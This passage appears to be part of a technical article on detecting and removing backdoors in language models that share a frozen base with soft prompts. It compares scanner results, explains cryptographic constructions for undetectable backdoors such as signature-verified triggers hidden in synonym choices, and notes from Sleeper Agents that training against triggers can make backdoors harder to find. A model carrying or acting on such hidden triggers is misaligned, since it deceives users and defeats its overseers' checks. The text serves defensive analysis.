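Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT and another scanner, *ICLScan*, on some of their own models. ICLScan is meant for models that users can reach only through a web interface, but in this test it detected backdoors only when it was given the attacker's goal in advance.

| Model | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
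| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The team was testing its own method against its rivals. The comparison lists only detection rates, not how often BAIT or ICLScan flags a clean model. BAIT's percentages correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, but the paper lists sets of 6, 12 and 12, so BAIT may have been run on slightly different sets. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that BAIT often ranked another string above the true answer and needed a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious.

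All of these tests are better suited to backdoors with a fixed trigger or a fixed answer. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to an obsession with a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Of the 512 texts the model generated without a question, only one related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. This tested the memorisation idea with one sampling setting and short outputs, not Microsoft's full scanner. Still, a topic can be worded in many ways, so there may be no single string to recover.

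Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using its scanner alongside other defences and says it works best on backdoors that produce a fixed answer. The scanner also needs the model's weights, which a supplier has for its own frozen base.

A scan of the base alone can also miss a backdoor that stays dormant until someone adds a learned prompt. Yang and colleagues planted such a backdoor in image classifiers, and six existing defences were largely ineffective against it.

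### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may never detect every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build backdoors that no efficient test will find. An efficient test is one whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem, which excludes trying every possible input.

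Their first construction uses digital signatures, the same tool that protects a model's files. The attacker starts with an honest classifier $h$ and adds a check. Split each input into a message $m$ and some extra details $s$. The altered classifier computes

$$\tilde{h}(m,s)=\begin{cases}\text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature of } m\\[2pt] h(m,s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

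The model contains only the public key, which can verify signatures but not create them, so a tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two classifiers differ. In a spam message, the attacker could hide $s$ in a long series of choices between synonyms, and each message would need a different signature. Even a tester who had intercepted several triggered messages couldn't make a new one.

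This construction hides the backdoor from anyone who can only send inputs and observe the answers, but someone with the weights might notice the part of the network that verifies signatures. The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data, though the proof covers only simple kinds of model. In one of them, training draws the first layer at random and learns only what comes after it. The attacker draws that layer from a slightly different distribution, and telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

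The second proof doesn't apply to a transformer with ordinary pre-training, so a complete inspection of such a model's weights might still reveal any backdoor. The backdoors in the scanner tests came from ordinary training on poisoned examples and left obvious traces, such as memorised triggers. An attacker can hardly build a signature check into a model by adding poisoned pages to the web, but a dishonest supplier who controls the weights might be able to build one. Against such a supplier, knowing who trained the model and how may be more useful than another scan.

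### Cancelling a backdoor with a soft prompt

If the supplier finds a backdoor, the quickest repair may be to block its trigger in incoming text. The filter also has to catch partial triggers, because these often activate the backdoor. In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor in the smallest Gemma model about half the time. Llama 3.1 also responded often to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini needed a closer match.

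Another repair leaves the weights alone and adds a soft prompt that counteracts the backdoor. *PromptFix* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) trains two sets of vectors against each other using a few labelled examples. One set, $T$, imitates a trigger by trying to cause wrong answers. The other, $F$, tries to keep the answers right whether or not $T$ is present. In outline, training solves

$$\min_F\Big[\mathcal{L}(F)+\max_T\,\mathcal{L}(F,T)\Big]$$

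where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the task. Afterwards the supplier discards $T$ and keeps $F$. The method doesn't have to recover the real trigger words, and the paper reports that it worked against several attacks on classifiers.

The repair protects only requests that include $F$. Since training uses the examples and loss of one task, a supplier with 200 tasks might need 200 repairing prompts. A real trigger that works very differently from anything $T$ found could still succeed.

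### Cleaning or replacing the base

The supplier could instead remove the backdoor from the weights once, for all tasks, for example by training the base on inputs that contain the recovered trigger, paired with normal answers. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* for the finding that training against a backdoor's apparent triggers made it harder to detect. The model may learn to ignore the versions of the trigger it was trained on and still respond to the original.

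Cleaning the model also changes its weights slightly. The existing soft prompts were trained for the old weights, so the supplier has to test all 200 again. If the change is small enough, most may still work or need only a little more training. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by cleaning one base model and measuring how well the old prompts work on it.

Replacing the base with an unrelated model usually makes the old prompts useless. A prompt for T5-Large has 1,024 numbers per vector, so it doesn't fit T5-XXL, which uses 4,096. T5-XXL and Llama-3-8B-Instruct have the same width, so a prompt for one would load into the other, but it wouldn't work because the numbers mean different things in each model's layers.

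Several groups have tried to translate prompts between models. Su, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, trained a small network to convert them. The converted prompts worked on the new model without further training if the network had learned from similar tasks. Using them as starting values for new prompts also sped up training and improved the results.

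In *Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts* (2022), Lester and three colleagues looked for ways to convert a prompt for use with a new model without any data from the prompt's task. In their best setting, 88.9% of the converted prompts beat simple baselines, but they still fell well short of newly trained ones. In *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023), Wu, Wu and Mou describe each learned vector by its similarity to words that both models know, then search for vectors with the same similarities in the new model.

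Converting a prompt without task data would help a supplier that had to delete a customer's messages after training. If the supplier still has the data, retraining is the safer choice, because a converted prompt needs thorough testing anyway.

### The cost compared with separate copies

Suppose the supplier had fully fine-tuned 200 copies of T5-XXL instead of training 200 soft prompts. The table compares the work each approach would require after someone discovers a backdoor in the original model.

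| Job | One frozen base, 200 soft prompts | 200 fine-tuned copies |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the weights | 42 GiB, plus 0.3 GiB of prompts | 8.2 TiB |
| Search the weights for the backdoor | once | up to 200 times |
| Clean the weights | once, then retest 200 prompts | up to 200 times, then retest each copy |
| Replace the base | retrain 200 prompts | fine-tune 200 new copies |

Sharing a base model saves the most work on inspecting and cleaning. It saves much less when the supplier replaces the base, because each task needs new training whether or not the base is shared. Su and colleagues note that prompt tuning takes much more training time than full fine-tuning. Training a 100-vector prompt for T5-XXL took nearly four hours on 16 chips, so training 200 prompts at that rate would take about a month on the same chips.

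One advantage of the separate copies is that fine-tuning may already have erased the backdoor from some of them. The supplier would still have to test every copy to find out which.

With a frozen base, the supplier can move tasks to a new model one at a time, starting with those that outsiders can reach. During the move, the supplier needs enough memory for both models, and the tasks still on the old one depend on monitoring for protection.
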